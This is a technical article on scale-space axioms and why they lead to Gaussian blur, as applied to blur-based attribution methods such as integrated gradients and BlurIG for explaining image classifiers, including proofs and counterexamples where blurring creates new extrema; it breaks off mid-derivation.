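# Scale-space axioms and the use of blurring to explain image classifiers

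## Explaining a classifier's decision by changing the image

Scale-space theory, a branch of computer vision, represents an image as a family that includes the original and increasingly smooth versions of it, until almost no detail remains. The scale-space axioms are conditions on how the smoothing may work. The central axiom, causality, requires all structure in a smoother image to originate in the sharper ones. Researchers developed the theory for tasks such as finding edges and blobs of different sizes. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) applied it to identifying which parts of a picture led a neural network to a particular label. Many methods for doing this change the picture and observe how the network's output changes. Xu and colleagues argued that if the change to the picture obeys the axioms, which in practice means using Gaussian blur, it cannot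 distort the result by adding new features.

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, a photo collection used in many experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels, including "goldfinch" and "steel arch bridge". Mathematically, a greyscale image is a function z(x, y) that gives the brightness at every point of a plane. A computer stores only a grid of samples from that function, the pixels, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The difference matters because a theorem about functions on the plane need not hold on a grid. The classifier receives the image as a list of numbers z₁, …, zₙ, and F(z) is its score for the label being explained.

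An attribution assigns each pixel a number that measures its contribution to that score. The number is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. These numbers can be shown as a map of colours over the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies attribution to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A specialist who doubts a grade can check whether the map highlights the lesions or something irrelevant.

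### Removal as a test of importance

The usual way to test whether part of an image matters to a classifier is to delete it. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) gave the example of a classifier that detects robins. Deleting a region of the photo should leave the score for "robin" high unless the region contained the robin. They searched for the smallest region whose deletion makes the score fall sharply, and offered that region as the explanation.

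Deleting part of an image is harder than dropping a word from a sentence, because a convolutional network (the standard design for image classifiers for most of the past decade) needs a complete grid of pixels. The deleted region therefore has to be filled with something. Fong and Vedaldi considered a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. Any such deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation, and the test assumes that it removes information without adding any.

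Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the assumption can fail badly. They blacked out square patches in a photo of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the result as a "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they removed. A photo with scattered black squares does look a little like a crossword. Across many ImageNet photos, the answers shifted toward a few unrelated labels such as "maze" and "carton", and once a quarter of the image was black, the labels had little relation to its content. The labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important pixels cannot be the main reason.

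This spoils the test because the score for "flatworm" may now fall either because the image has lost evidence for a flatworm or because it has gained evidence for a crossword. Classifiers commonly report their scores as probabilities that add up to one, so a rise for "crossword puzzle" lowers "flatworm" even if the worm is still in plain view. A method that treats every fall as a loss of evidence will then count whatever pixels the black squares covered as evidence for a flatworm. Jain and colleagues tested the consequence with LIME, a method that switches image regions off and on and scores each by its effect. They repeated it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top regions from one colour agreed with those from another hardly better than randomly chosen regions would.

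The problem extends beyond puzzles and older networks. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan that they gave to a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Its classification changed from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible.

The word "artifact" covers this kind of failure, though authors use it in different ways. Fong and Vedaldi meant inputs that make a network produce nonsensical outputs. Their search for a small deletion mask sometimes found such inputs. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky but did not delete the pole, as it should have. They noticed that constant colours and noise produced these masks more easily than blur did, because both allow sharp contrasts. In the debate over the scale-space axioms,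 an artifact is a feature that the perturbation adds to the image, or a region highlighted in the explanation because of that feature.

### Baselines, paths and integrated gradients

Some methods change the whole image gradually and leave no holes. They need a baseline, which is an image z′ that stands for "no information", and a path, which is a continuous sequence of images from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues asked that the baseline convey "a complete absence of signal" and suggested a black image for object recognition. With a black baseline, however, black pixels cannot receive credit, even where they make up the object, as on a killer whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares this choice of baseline to a medical model in which a blood sugar level of zero stands for "not measured", although a real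 level of zero would be fatal.

The method uses a path because the gradient at the input can be zero even for a pixel that matters a great deal. The gradient ∂F/∂zᵢ measures only how fast the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated the problem with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x accounts for the entire rise. Adding up the gradients from 0 to 2 recovers the full rise of 1.

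Write γ(α) for the image at stage α of the path, with γ(0) = z′ and γ(1) = z. The attribution to pixel i is then

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂γᵢ) · (dγᵢ/dα) dα.

At each stage, the formula multiplies the sensitivity of the score to pixel i by the amount the pixel is changing at that moment, and the integral adds up the products. Every method of this form is a path method. Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, uses the straight line γ(α) = z′ + α(z − z′), on which all pixels move from their baseline value to their final value at a constant rate. The rate for pixel i is zᵢ − z′ᵢ, so the formula becomes

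IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂zᵢ (z′ + α(z − z′)) dα.

With a black baseline, the classifier's inputs along this path are the same photo at every brightness from black to normal. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

An exact value for the total exists because path methods satisfy completeness: the attributions add up to the difference in score between input and baseline. The proof takes one line, with the chain rule in the middle and the fundamental theorem of calculus at the end:

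Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (∂F/∂γᵢ)(dγᵢ/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(γ(α)) dα = F(z) − F(z′).

Nothing in this line depends on the route. It needs only the right endpoints and a score that is smooth enough along the path. (Common networks have kinks, where the gradient does not exist, but a path normally crosses these only at isolated points.)

Choosing the baseline therefore fixes the total, but not how it is divided among the pixels. For example, suppose a classifier has two pixels and the score F = z₁z₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this example to show how attributions depend on the baseline, but it also shows how they depend on the path. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the straight-line path gives each pixel ½. If z₁ instead rises to 1 before z₂ starts to rise, the score stays at 0 while z₁ changes, so z₁ gets 0 and z₂ gets 1. The attributions sum to 1 on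 both paths, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them.

Completeness also doesn't protect against artifacts. Suppose images halfway along the path contain a shape that is in neither the baseline nor the input, and the score rises as the shape appears and falls as it fades. The two changes cancel in the total, but they need not cancel at each pixel. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated a related effect in two dimensions. They moved a small bump in the function F around a circle, always far from the input, and the IG attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line between baseline and input. The explanation includes the classifier's responses to the intermediate images in the same way as its response to the real photo.

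Sundararajan and colleagues derived IG from axioms of their own, and in 2017 they argued that this approach ruled out artifacts caused by the attribution method rather than by the data or the network. Those axioms constrain how a method divides the credit, but not what the images along the path look like. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that they do not guarantee that the straight line gives a faithful explanation. Sundararajan also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which shows IG with a noise baseline highlighting spots outside a starfish and traces them to features that the noise had created along the path.

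### A path made of blurred images

The alternative is to reach the input from a blurred version of itself. Scale-space theory writes the family of smoothed images as L(x, y, t), where the scale parameter t is the amount of smoothing and L(x, y, 0) is the original image. In Gaussian blur, each point takes on a weighted average of the brightness around it:

L(x, y, t) = ∬ g(u, v, t) z(x − u, y − v) du dv, with g(u, v, t) = (1/2πt) · e^(−(u² + v²)/2t).

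The weighting function g, called the kernel, is shaped like a round bell, and t is its variance along each axis. Many authors state the standard deviation σ = √t instead, so the blur of σ = 10 pixels that Fong and Vedaldi used corresponds to t = 100.

Judging whether blurring adds structure requires a definition of structure, and the theory mostly uses local extrema. A local maximum is a point brighter than all nearby points, and a local minimum is a point darker than all nearby points. Consider, for example, a dark line with two equally bright points, at positions −3 and +3. At t = 1, blurring has turned them into two narrow hills of height 0.40, with an almost black valley between them. At t = 4, the hills have sunk to 0.20 and the valley has risen to 0.13. At t = 9, the hills and valley merge into a single broad hill in the middle, 0.16 high, which keeps sinking as t increases. Two maxima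 and a minimum have become one maximum, and no new extremum appeared at any stage.

The midpoint of that line first brightens and then darkens, which no pixel does on IG's straight path. Completeness still holds on such paths. But *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that some other guarantees hold only for paths on which each pixel's value changes in one direction, so not everything proved about IG applies to a blur path.

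A two-dimensional image also has saddle points, which are neither maxima nor minima. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the ridge between two summits and the highest point on the road across the ridge. Saddle points can't occur in one dimension, so the example of the two lights may not carry over to photographs.

Xu and colleagues claim that a family of images obeying the scale-space axioms only loses structure as t grows. Any change in the score along the family must then come from something that was in the picture, and explanations built on the family "will also be free of artifacts". Their method, blur integrated gradients (BlurIG), applies the path formula above to the images L(x, y, t) as t runs from a large value down to zero.

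The argument depends mostly on the step from images to explanations. Xu and colleagues assume that visual features such as edges and textures correspond to local extrema, but a plain edge between a dark half and a bright half has none, because the brightness only increases from one side to the other. A network may also respond to properties that counting extrema doesn't capture, including smoothness. A heavily blurred photo can also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues call the method a "best-effort" attempt to use perturbations that only destroy information.

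Different parts of the claim therefore need different kinds of evidence. Proofs can establish what Gaussian blur does to extrema, and a single counterexample can refute a version of the axiom that is too strong. Software blurs a grid of pixels with an approximate kernel, so the kernels in use require separate analysis. These mathematical results concern only the images. To learn how a network responds to blurred images, one has to blur photographs and record the labels it assigns. Benchmarks evaluate the maps, often by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. This brings back the problem of how to delete pixels. When Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests, their blurred baseline did especially well if they also deleted the pixels by blurring.

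## Proofs: what the axioms require and why they lead to Gaussian blur

A moving average, an out-of-focus lens and Gaussian blur all remove detail from an image. Uniqueness theorems each start from a short list of axioms and show that only Gaussian blur satisfies all of them. The oldest of these theorems predate today's image classifiers by decades and address how a vision system should process an image before it has any information about what the image shows. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny (1994), in *Linear scale-space*, argue that the first steps should then involve as few irreversible choices as possible. Most of the axioms therefore require the processing to treat all positions, directions and scales alike. Only the causality axiom concerns whether processing creates new structure, so a guarantee against artifacts has to depend on that axiom.

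### The axioms

T(t) denotes the operation that smooths an image z by the amount t, giving L(·, t) = T(t)z. The dot stands for all points of the plane at once.

Linearity requires T(t)(az₁ + bz₂) = aT(t)z₁ + bT(t)z₂ for all images z₁ and z₂ and all numbers a and b. Doubling the contrast of a photo therefore doubles the contrast of its smoothed versions. Without linearity, a filter could treat faint and strong features by different rules. *Generalized Gaussian scale-space axiomatics* (Lindeberg, 2010) mentions non-linear filters that enhance contrast and can thereby create edges absent from the original data.

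Shift invariance requires T(t)Sz = ST(t)z for every shift S of the image. Shifting a photo and then smoothing it gives the same result as smoothing it and then shifting it. Lindeberg (2017) justifies this in *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* by saying that an object's interpretation should not depend on its position. Without the axiom, smoothing might remove the detail of a bird's feathers at t = 4 if the bird is on the left of the picture, but at t = 9 if it is on the right.

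Symmetry restricts the kernel k, the weights used to average neighbouring points. Xu and colleagues require the kernel to stay the same when it is mirrored, so that k(−x, y, t) = k(x, y, t), and when its axes are swapped, so that k(y, x, t) = k(x, y, t). Others require full rotational symmetry, so the weight depends only on distance from the centre. An asymmetric kernel could erase vertical stripes and leave horizontal ones, or shift the whole picture sideways as it blurs.

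The semigroup property requires T(t₁)T(t₂) = T(t₁ + t₂), meaning that smoothing twice must give the same result as smoothing once by the total. For kernels, the condition is k(·, t₁) ∗ k(·, t₂) = k(·, t₁ + t₂), where ∗ is convolution, the weighted averaging written out for the Gaussian in the previous section. Gaussian kernels satisfy it because their variances add. For example, a blur with σ = 3 pixels followed by one with σ = 4 equals a single blur with σ = 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

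A moving average lacks the semigroup property, as a pattern of stripes shows. If the averaging window is exactly one period wide, every window contains equal amounts of light and dark, and the result is a uniform grey. If the window grows to one and a half periods, the stripes return with 21% of their original contrast, and light and dark have changed places. The semigroup property rules this out, because every image in the family must follow from any sharper one by smoothing, and smoothing a uniform grey leaves it uniform. Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of stripes with period λ by e^(−2π²t/λ²), which shrinks steadily as t grows and never changes sign.

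The family must also change smoothly with t. Continuity requires L(·, t) to approach the original image z as t goes to zero, and differentiability requires the rate of change ∂L/∂t to exist. A rule that replaces a photo with its average grey for every t above zero satisfies the semigroup property, since averaging a flat image changes nothing, but it violates continuity because it jumps from the photo to the flat image in one step. An attribution method that adds up changes along a path would then have no gradual changes to sum.

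*The Structure of Images* (Koenderink, 1984) introduced causality, which requires every feature in a blurred image to have a "cause" in the sharper ones but allows features of the sharper images to vanish. The literature contains three precise versions of this requirement.

Koenderink's own version uses level surfaces. If the smoothed images are stacked with t as the height, all points with the same brightness L₀ form a surface, given by L(x, y, t) = L₀. Under causality, no new surface can begin at a height t > 0.

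Non-creation counts extrema. The number of local maxima and minima of L(·, t) must never grow as t increases.

Non-enhancement concerns the brightness of extrema:

∂L/∂t ≤ 0 at every local maximum, and ∂L/∂t ≥ 0 at every local minimum.

Formally, the condition applies to non-degenerate extrema, which are peaks or troughs where the signal curves away in every direction. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with the one-dimensional signal x² + 1. Gaussian blur turns this into x² + 1 + t, so the minimum rises from 1 to 1 + t.

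In one dimension, each of the three versions leads to the Gaussian when combined with the other axioms. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny explain that in two dimensions the level-surface and non-enhancement versions still coincide. If a local maximum got brighter, it would reach a brightness that its surroundings had not had before, and a new level surface would start there. The non-creation version can't be used in two dimensions, because no nontrivial linear smoothing satisfies it for every image.

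In their argument about explanations, Xu and colleagues define causality as non-enhancement, conclude that "features should only be destroyed as t increases", and call non-enhancement an even stronger statement. This wording is fair for one-dimensional signals but too strong for photographs, where Gaussian blur satisfies non-enhancement and can still produce a new extremum.

### From smoothing to a differential equation

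Linearity and shift invariance together imply that the smoothing is a convolution. An image is a sum of points of light with different strengths. Let k(x, y, t) be the blurred image of one point of strength 1 at the origin. Shift invariance means that a point anywhere else produces the same blurred patch, moved to that point's position. Linearity means that the blurred image is the sum of these patches, each multiplied by its point's strength. This sum is the same convolution integral as for Gaussian blur, with k in place of g. The only open question is which kernels k to use.

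The semigroup property makes it enough to know what a very small amount of smoothing does. To get from scale t to scale t + h, one applies T(h) to the image at scale t, so

(L(·, t + h) − L(·, t)) / h = (T(h)L(·, t) − L(·, t)) / h.

As h shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches AL(·, t), where A is an operation that does not depend on t. Mathematicians call it the infinitesimal generator. The whole family then obeys the differential equation

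∂L/∂t = AL.

The reasoning resembles the one that leads from f(s + t) = f(s)f(t) to the exponential function, which grows or decays at a fixed rate. It needs continuity, because otherwise the limit may not exist. Lindeberg's 2010 proof assumes a somewhat stronger form of continuity, so that the derivative exists at every point of the image and its sign can be checked at an extremum.

Many operations A are still possible. Since A is linear and treats all positions alike, it multiplies any wave-like pattern of frequency ω by a number −a(ω), so the pattern's amplitude is proportional to e^(−a(ω)t). Each choice of the function a gives a different way to smooth, and the causality axiom is needed to choose among them.

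### What causality forces at an extremum

Koenderink found the answer by looking closely at one extremum. Suppose the image at scale t₀ has a local maximum of brightness L₀. Write L_t, L_xx and so on for the derivatives of L at that point. The first derivatives in x and y are zero there, so for small steps δx, δy and δt

L ≈ L₀ + L_t δt + ½Q, with Q = L_xx δx² + 2L_xy δx δy + L_yy δy².

Because the point is a maximum, Q is negative for every step away from it. On the level surface L = L₀ the two correction terms must cancel, which gives

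δt = −Q / (2L_t).

The numerator −Q is positive, so δt has the same sign as L_t in every direction. If L_t is negative, the surface is a dome that lies on the side of the sharper images and closes at the maximum, so brightness L₀ existed nearby at finer scales and disappears here. If L_t is positive, the surface is a bowl that starts at the maximum and opens toward the blurrier images. Brightness L₀ then appears in a neighbourhood where the sharper images did not have it, which violates causality.

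At a local maximum L_t must therefore be negative. So is the Laplacian ∇²L = L_xx + L_yy, the sum of the two curvatures. At a local minimum the same argument makes both positive. Koenderink wrote the relation as ∇²L = α²L_t, where α is a function that is never zero. Since nobody knows in advance where an image will have its extrema, he required the equation to hold everywhere. Equal treatment of all positions and directions then leaves α depending on scale alone. Relabelling the scale removes it, and the result is the diffusion equation:

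∂L/∂t = ½∇²L.

Physicists use this equation to describe how heat spreads through a uniform plate, with L as the temperature and t as time. (Koenderink has 1 in place of ½, and Xu and colleagues have ¼. The difference lies only in the units of t.)

The step from extrema to all other points is the least rigorous part of this argument. Matching signs at extrema is not enough to make L_t proportional to the Laplacian. For example, L_xx + 2L_yy is also negative at every maximum, and only Koenderink's assumption about directions excludes it.

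Lindeberg's 2010 proof replaces that step with a series of test images, each of which would violate non-enhancement if A contained a disallowed term. The first test shows that A's output at a point depends only on the image immediately around it. Suppose an image has one small bright spot, whose peak changes at a rate C₁ ≤ 0, and we add β times another pattern that is zero everywhere near the spot. The spot remains a local maximum with the same height and shape, but by linearity its rate of change is now C₁ + βC₂, where C₂ is the effect of the distant pattern. If C₂ were not zero, some value of β would make this rate positive, and the maximum would get brighter. So C₂ is zero for every distant pattern, and A must be a combination of derivatives at the point.

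High derivatives fail the next test. The image x² + y² + βx³ has a local minimum at the origin whatever the value of β. If A contained the third derivative in x with a coefficient c, it would add 6cβ to the rate of change at the minimum, and a suitable β would make the minimum darker. The same construction works for every order above two. (Lindeberg lets the test images fall smoothly to zero far from the origin, so that they are legitimate inputs.)

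A term proportional to L itself also fails, because in the image x² + y² + β, β changes the brightness of the minimum without changing its shape. For example, under the equation ∂L/∂t = −L, an image z fades as e^(−t)z. Fading keeps all extrema in place and creates none, but it darkens any local minimum of positive brightness, which non-enhancement forbids.

Only first and second derivatives remain:

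∂L/∂t = ½(aL_xx + 2bL_xy + cL_yy) − dL_x − eL_y.

First derivatives vanish at an extremum, so causality doesn't restrict d and e, which make the image drift as it blurs. The coefficients a, b and c must form a matrix without negative eigenvalues, because a negative one would sharpen the image in some direction. The equation must also stay the same when the x-axis is mirrored or the axes are swapped. Mirroring the x-axis reverses the signs of L_xy and L_x, so b and d must be zero. Swapping the axes then requires a = c and e = d = 0. This leaves a multiple of the Laplacian, and rescaling t removes the factor. Together with causality, the two symmetries that Xu and colleagues assume allow only round kernels, whereas alone they would also allow kernels with a square outline.

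The remaining step is to solve the equation. The Laplacian of a wave-like pattern of frequency ω is −|ω|² times the pattern, so the pattern fades as e^(−|ω|²t/2). A single point of light contains all frequencies in equal strength. Multiplying each by this factor and adding them up gives the Gaussian kernel g.

The converse is much easier to prove. At a non-degenerate maximum, both L_xx and L_yy are negative, so the diffusion equation gives ∂L/∂t < 0. At a minimum the signs reverse. The Laplacian measures how a point compares with its surroundings, since the average brightness on a small circle of radius r exceeds the brightness at its centre by about r²∇²L/4. Diffusion moves the brightness at every point toward the average of its neighbours, so maxima darken and minima brighten. The midpoint between the two lights in the previous section first brightens and then darkens because it turns from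 a minimum into a maximum at t = 9.

At a saddle point, one of the two curvatures is positive and the other negative. The brightness there can rise or fall as the blur increases, and non-enhancement does not restrict it.

### Why a one-dimensional signal cannot gain extrema

In one dimension the diffusion equation also guarantees non-creation. The simplest case is the function

L(x, t) = x³ + 3xt.

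It solves the equation, since ∂L/∂t = 3x and half the second derivative in x is ½ · 6x = 3x. Its extrema lie where the slope 3x² + 3t is zero, at x = ±√(−t), so they exist only while t is negative. (t can be negative here because only differences in t matter, and this example measures t from the moment the extrema meet.) At t = −1 the curve has a maximum of 2 at x = −1 and a minimum of −2 at x = 1. By t = −¼ the maximum has fallen to ¼ at x = −½, and the minimum has risen to −¼ at x = ½. At t = 0 they merge into a flat spot that is neither a maximum nor a minimum. After that, the slope is positive everywhere.

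The function x³ − 3xt describes the reverse process, in which two extrema appear from nothing. But its rate of change in t is −3x while half its second derivative in x is still 3x, so it does not solve the diffusion equation and no one-dimensional blur can produce it.

The general proof uses the slope of the signal, L_x. Differentiation commutes with convolution, so L_x also obeys the diffusion equation. Extrema are the points where L_x changes sign. If a new pair of extrema appeared at some scale, the signal would, for example, fall between them and rise on either side. In a diagram with x across and t upward, the interval between them would grow into a region of negative slope. The slope would be zero where the region begins and along both its sides, but negative inside. By the maximum principle, diffusion cannot produce these negative values, because the lowest value inside the region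 would be a minimum, and minima can only rise.

The same principle holds in two dimensions, but it no longer prevents new extrema. An extremum now requires L_x and L_y to be zero at the same point. Neither derivative can form a new island, but the curves where they are zero move as t grows and can start to cross at a new point.

In *Scale-Space Filtering*, Witkin illustrated the one-dimensional result by plotting a signal's inflection points, where the second derivative is zero, against position and the width of the blur. The curves formed arches, closed at the top and open at the bottom, so every inflection point in a heavily blurred signal could be traced down to an exact position in the original. He also noticed that when an interval between inflection points survived over a wide range of blur, people tended to spot it at first glance.

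In one dimension, some other kernels share this guarantee with Gaussians. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny describe the complete classification, which Lindeberg derived in 1990 from theorems Isaac Schoenberg had published around 1950. A kernel never adds extrema to any signal if and only if it can be built from Gaussians and one-sided exponentials, which jump up and then decay, together with shifts and changes of overall brightness. The semigroup property rules out the exponentials because it requires the kernel for t to consist of n identical steps of size t/n, for every whole number n, and each step must itself belong to the classification. A Gaussian splits into any number of narrower Gaussians, but a single exponential can't be split into two equal kernels of the permitted kind, nor a chain of five identical exponentials into six. Symmetry then excludes the shift, and the condition that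 the weights add up to one fixes the brightness.

### Who proved what

Taizo Iijima derived Gaussian smoothing from axioms as early as 1962, but hardly anyone outside Japan knew of this work until Joachim Weickert, Seiji Ishikawa and Atsushi Imiya drew attention to it in 1999. By then, researchers in Europe and the United States had worked out the theory again.

Witkin coined the term "scale space" in 1983. In a technical report that year, Jean Babaud, Witkin and two colleagues proved that, for one-dimensional signals, only the Gaussian has the property Witkin had relied on. The report appeared in a journal in 1986. Koenderink heard about the theorem from Witkin at a conference in 1983. In a note at the end of his 1984 paper, he recalls that the proof was apparently complicated and offered no intuitive insight, and that he saw at once how to adapt one of his own proofs to two dimensions.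 He assumed causality, in the version with level surfaces, and equal treatment of positions and directions. In 1986, Alan Yuille and Tomaso Poggio published a related theorem about the curves on which the Laplacian of the blurred image is zero, which were then a popular way to find edges.

Koenderink's paper also contains an error that matters for the later use of the theory. He correctly described how a maximum or minimum meets a saddle point and both vanish, which is the two-dimensional counterpart of the cubic example above, but he concluded from this that the total number of extrema "cannot increase". That conclusion holds only in one dimension, because in two or more dimensions an extremum and a saddle point can also appear together.

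In 1990, Lindeberg started from non-creation in one dimension. He needed a different axiom for signals with more dimensions, partly because level surfaces make no sense on a grid of pixels, so he introduced non-enhancement. In 1996 he proved the corresponding theorem for continuous images, still assuming rotationally symmetric kernels. The proof with test images, published as a report in 2010 and in a journal in 2011, does not assume symmetry. Its conclusion is weaker because it leaves the coefficients a to e in the equation above, which reduce to one if symmetry is also assumed.

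Xu and colleagues cite Lindeberg's theorem that the Gaussian is the only kernel that satisfies symmetry, the semigroup property, continuity and causality. But they state it for sums over pixels, where the kernel that satisfies the axioms differs slightly from a Gaussian.

### Scale invariance in place of causality

Another route to the Gaussian does not mention extrema at all. In 1992 Florack and colleagues, in *Scale and the differential structure of images*, borrowed an argument from physics: the result of smoothing should not depend on whether someone measures lengths in millimetres or inches. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny give a version of the derivation. Let σ be the width of the blur, as a length, and let k̂ be the factor by which the blur multiplies a pattern of frequency ω. A frequency is a number of cycles per unit of length. The product ωσ therefore has no units, and k̂ may depend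 on nothing else. Adding linearity, shift invariance, rotational symmetry and the semigroup property leaves

k̂ = e^(−|ωσ|^p / 2),

with one free number p > 0. The Gaussian is the case p = 2.

Florack and colleagues fixed p by requiring separability, which means that one can blur an image along its rows and then along its columns. Lindeberg (2013), in *Generalized axiomatic scale-space theory*, objects that separability and rotational symmetry together already imply a Gaussian, which makes the other conditions unnecessary. Separability also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Eric Pauwels and colleagues showed in 1995 that, without assuming separability, the change at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings if p is an even whole number, and that among those values only p = 2 gives a kernel without negative weights.

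The case p = 4 shows why negative weights are a problem. The variance of a kernel equals the downward curvature of k̂ at frequency zero. For p = 4 that curvature is zero, so some of the weights must be negative, because a spread-out kernel without negative weights has positive variance. Blurring a bright dot on a grey background with this kernel surrounds the dot with a fringe darker than the background. Anyone who saw only the blurred image would take the fringe for part of the scene.

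Values of p below 2 keep all weights positive, but the kernels have long tails. For p = 1 the result is the Poisson kernel,

k(x, y) = a / (2π(a² + x² + y²)^(3/2)),

where a measures the amount of smoothing. Michael Felsberg and Gerald Sommer built a scale-space theory on it in 2004. It satisfies every neutrality axiom and still violates non-enhancement, because distant light reaches every point too quickly. Take two points of light on a line, 10 pixels apart, one of them 150 times as strong as the other, and smooth them with the one-dimensional version of this kernel. At a = 1 the weaker light is still a separate local maximum, and it is getting brighter.

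A blur with positive weights that add up to one cannot make any point brighter than the brightest point of the original. The Poisson example shows that this is not enough to protect smaller features. Lindeberg's 2010 report draws the same distinction between the maximum principle, which limits the extremes of a whole image, and non-enhancement, which applies to each local maximum and minimum.

### Smoothing without one of the other axioms

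If we drop the semigroup property, we can also smooth one-dimensional signals with exponentials. The two-sided kernel e^(−|x|/a), for instance, never adds an extremum to a signal. One-sided exponentials are useful for signals that arrive over time, because they use only past values.

Without linearity, the amount of smoothing can adapt to the image. For example, a filter can blur along an edge but hardly at all across it, so an object's outline stays sharp while its texture disappears. According to Lindeberg's 2013 overview, Weickert studied non-linear families with properties similar to non-enhancement. Linearity keeps the theory simple and the smoothing neutral, but some non-linear methods also avoid enhancing extrema.

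Giving up symmetry has the most direct consequence for explanations. It allows Gaussians that are longer in one direction than in another, and even a blur that runs only along the rows of an image. This blur obeys ∂L/∂t = ½L_xx, which is negative or zero at every maximum, so it satisfies non-enhancement. Suppose one path applies ordinary Gaussian blur to a photo up to some large t, while another blurs along the rows to the same t, then along the columns to t. Because the Gaussian is separable, both paths end with the same image, and neither enhances an extremum along the way. By completeness, their attributions have the same total, but can divide it differently among the pixels because the intermediate images differ. Causality gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. The case for round Gaussian blur rests on symmetry, which requires treating all directions equally but has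 no bearing on whether the path adds features to the image.

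## Counterexamples: blurring that creates a new bright spot

In two dimensions, Gaussian blur can turn an ordinary image point into an extremum without violating non-enhancement. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams (2003) note in *On the number of modes of a Gaussian mixture* that some proofs from the 1980s claimed the opposite.

### Two hills and a narrow ridge

The best-known counterexample comes from medical imaging. Lifshitz and Pizer (1990), in *A Multiresolution Hierarchical Approach to Image Segmentation Based on Intensity Extrema*, divided CT scans of the abdomen into regions by following each extremum through a stack of increasingly blurred copies. Ideally, every extremum in the stack would trace back to one in the original scan. To show that some do not, they treated brightness as height and described two broad mountains, one higher than the other, with a deep, wide valley between them.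 A thin ramp climbs across the valley from the lower summit to the higher one, so the lower summit is not a local maximum.

Blurring hardly changes the mountains, but the ramp sinks quickly because it has a deep valley on each side. Once the ramp sags in the middle, every path from the lower summit leads down, and the image has a second maximum. The lowest point along the sagging ramp is a saddle point. With much more blur, the two mountains merge into one and the extra maximum disappears.

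Blurring lowers a narrow ridge much faster than a wide hill. If both are Gaussian, a round hill with standard deviation s keeps s²/(s² + t) of its height after a blur of variance t = σ², and a long ridge whose cross-section has standard deviation r keeps r/√(r² + t). For s = 10 pixels and r = 1 pixel, a blur of σ = 2 pixels leaves the hill 96% of its height and the ridge 45%.

The lower summit gets darker at every stage, so non-enhancement holds throughout. The summit becomes a maximum only because the ramp next to it darkens faster. The brightness along the ramp, a one-dimensional signal, gains a maximum and a minimum. This doesn't contradict the one-dimensional theorem, because that theorem covers blur along the line, and here most of the light leaves the line sideways.

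Chen and Edelsbrunner (2011), in *Diffusion Runs Low on Persistence Fast*, use a symmetric version, in which two equal mountains support an arched bridge. The image starts with one maximum, at the top of the arch, then has two, on the mountains, and finally one again. They point out that, with a suitable bridge, the gap between the mountains can become as deep as one likes. A created feature can therefore be about as strong as anything else in the blurred image. A photo of a white dumbbell with a thin bar on a black floor behaves similarly, because the bar fades first and leaves two separate white discs.

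Lifshitz and Pizer called the creation of extrema undesirable but kept Gaussian blur because it creates no new brightness levels. They considered other smoothing methods worse, since those might create both new extrema and new brightness levels.

### Three dots and a fourth bright spot

The ridge example needs a carefully built landscape, but blurring can also create a new maximum in an image of just three points of light on a black background. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams proved that blurring M points on a line never produces more than M maxima. They conjectured the same for two or more dimensions, and their computer searches found no exception. The mathematician J. J. Duistermaat then sent them the three-point counterexample, which they analysed later that year in *An isotropic Gaussian mixture can have more modes than components* (2003).

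Place three equally bright dots at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, and let their strengths add up to 1. All three contribute equally to the brightness at the centre, which is

c(t) = (1/2πt) · e^(−1/(2t)).

Its rate of change is c′(t) = c(t) · (1 − 2t)/(2t²). The centre therefore brightens until t = ½, as light from the dots reaches it, and then darkens as the light spreads further out.

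Because the triangle is symmetric, the image at its centre has zero slope and the same curvature in every direction, so L_xx = L_yy. The diffusion equation then gives L_xx = ½∇²L = c′(t). While the centre is getting brighter, the curvature is positive and the centre is a local minimum. Both c′ and L_xx change sign at t = ½, or σ = 0.7071, so the centre becomes a local maximum just as its brightness starts to fall, as non-enhancement requires.

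The three original spots still exist at that moment. On the line from the centre to a corner, the brightness at distance x from the centre is

L(x, t) = (1/6πt) · e^(−(1 − x)²/(2t)) · (1 + 2e^(−3x/(2t))).

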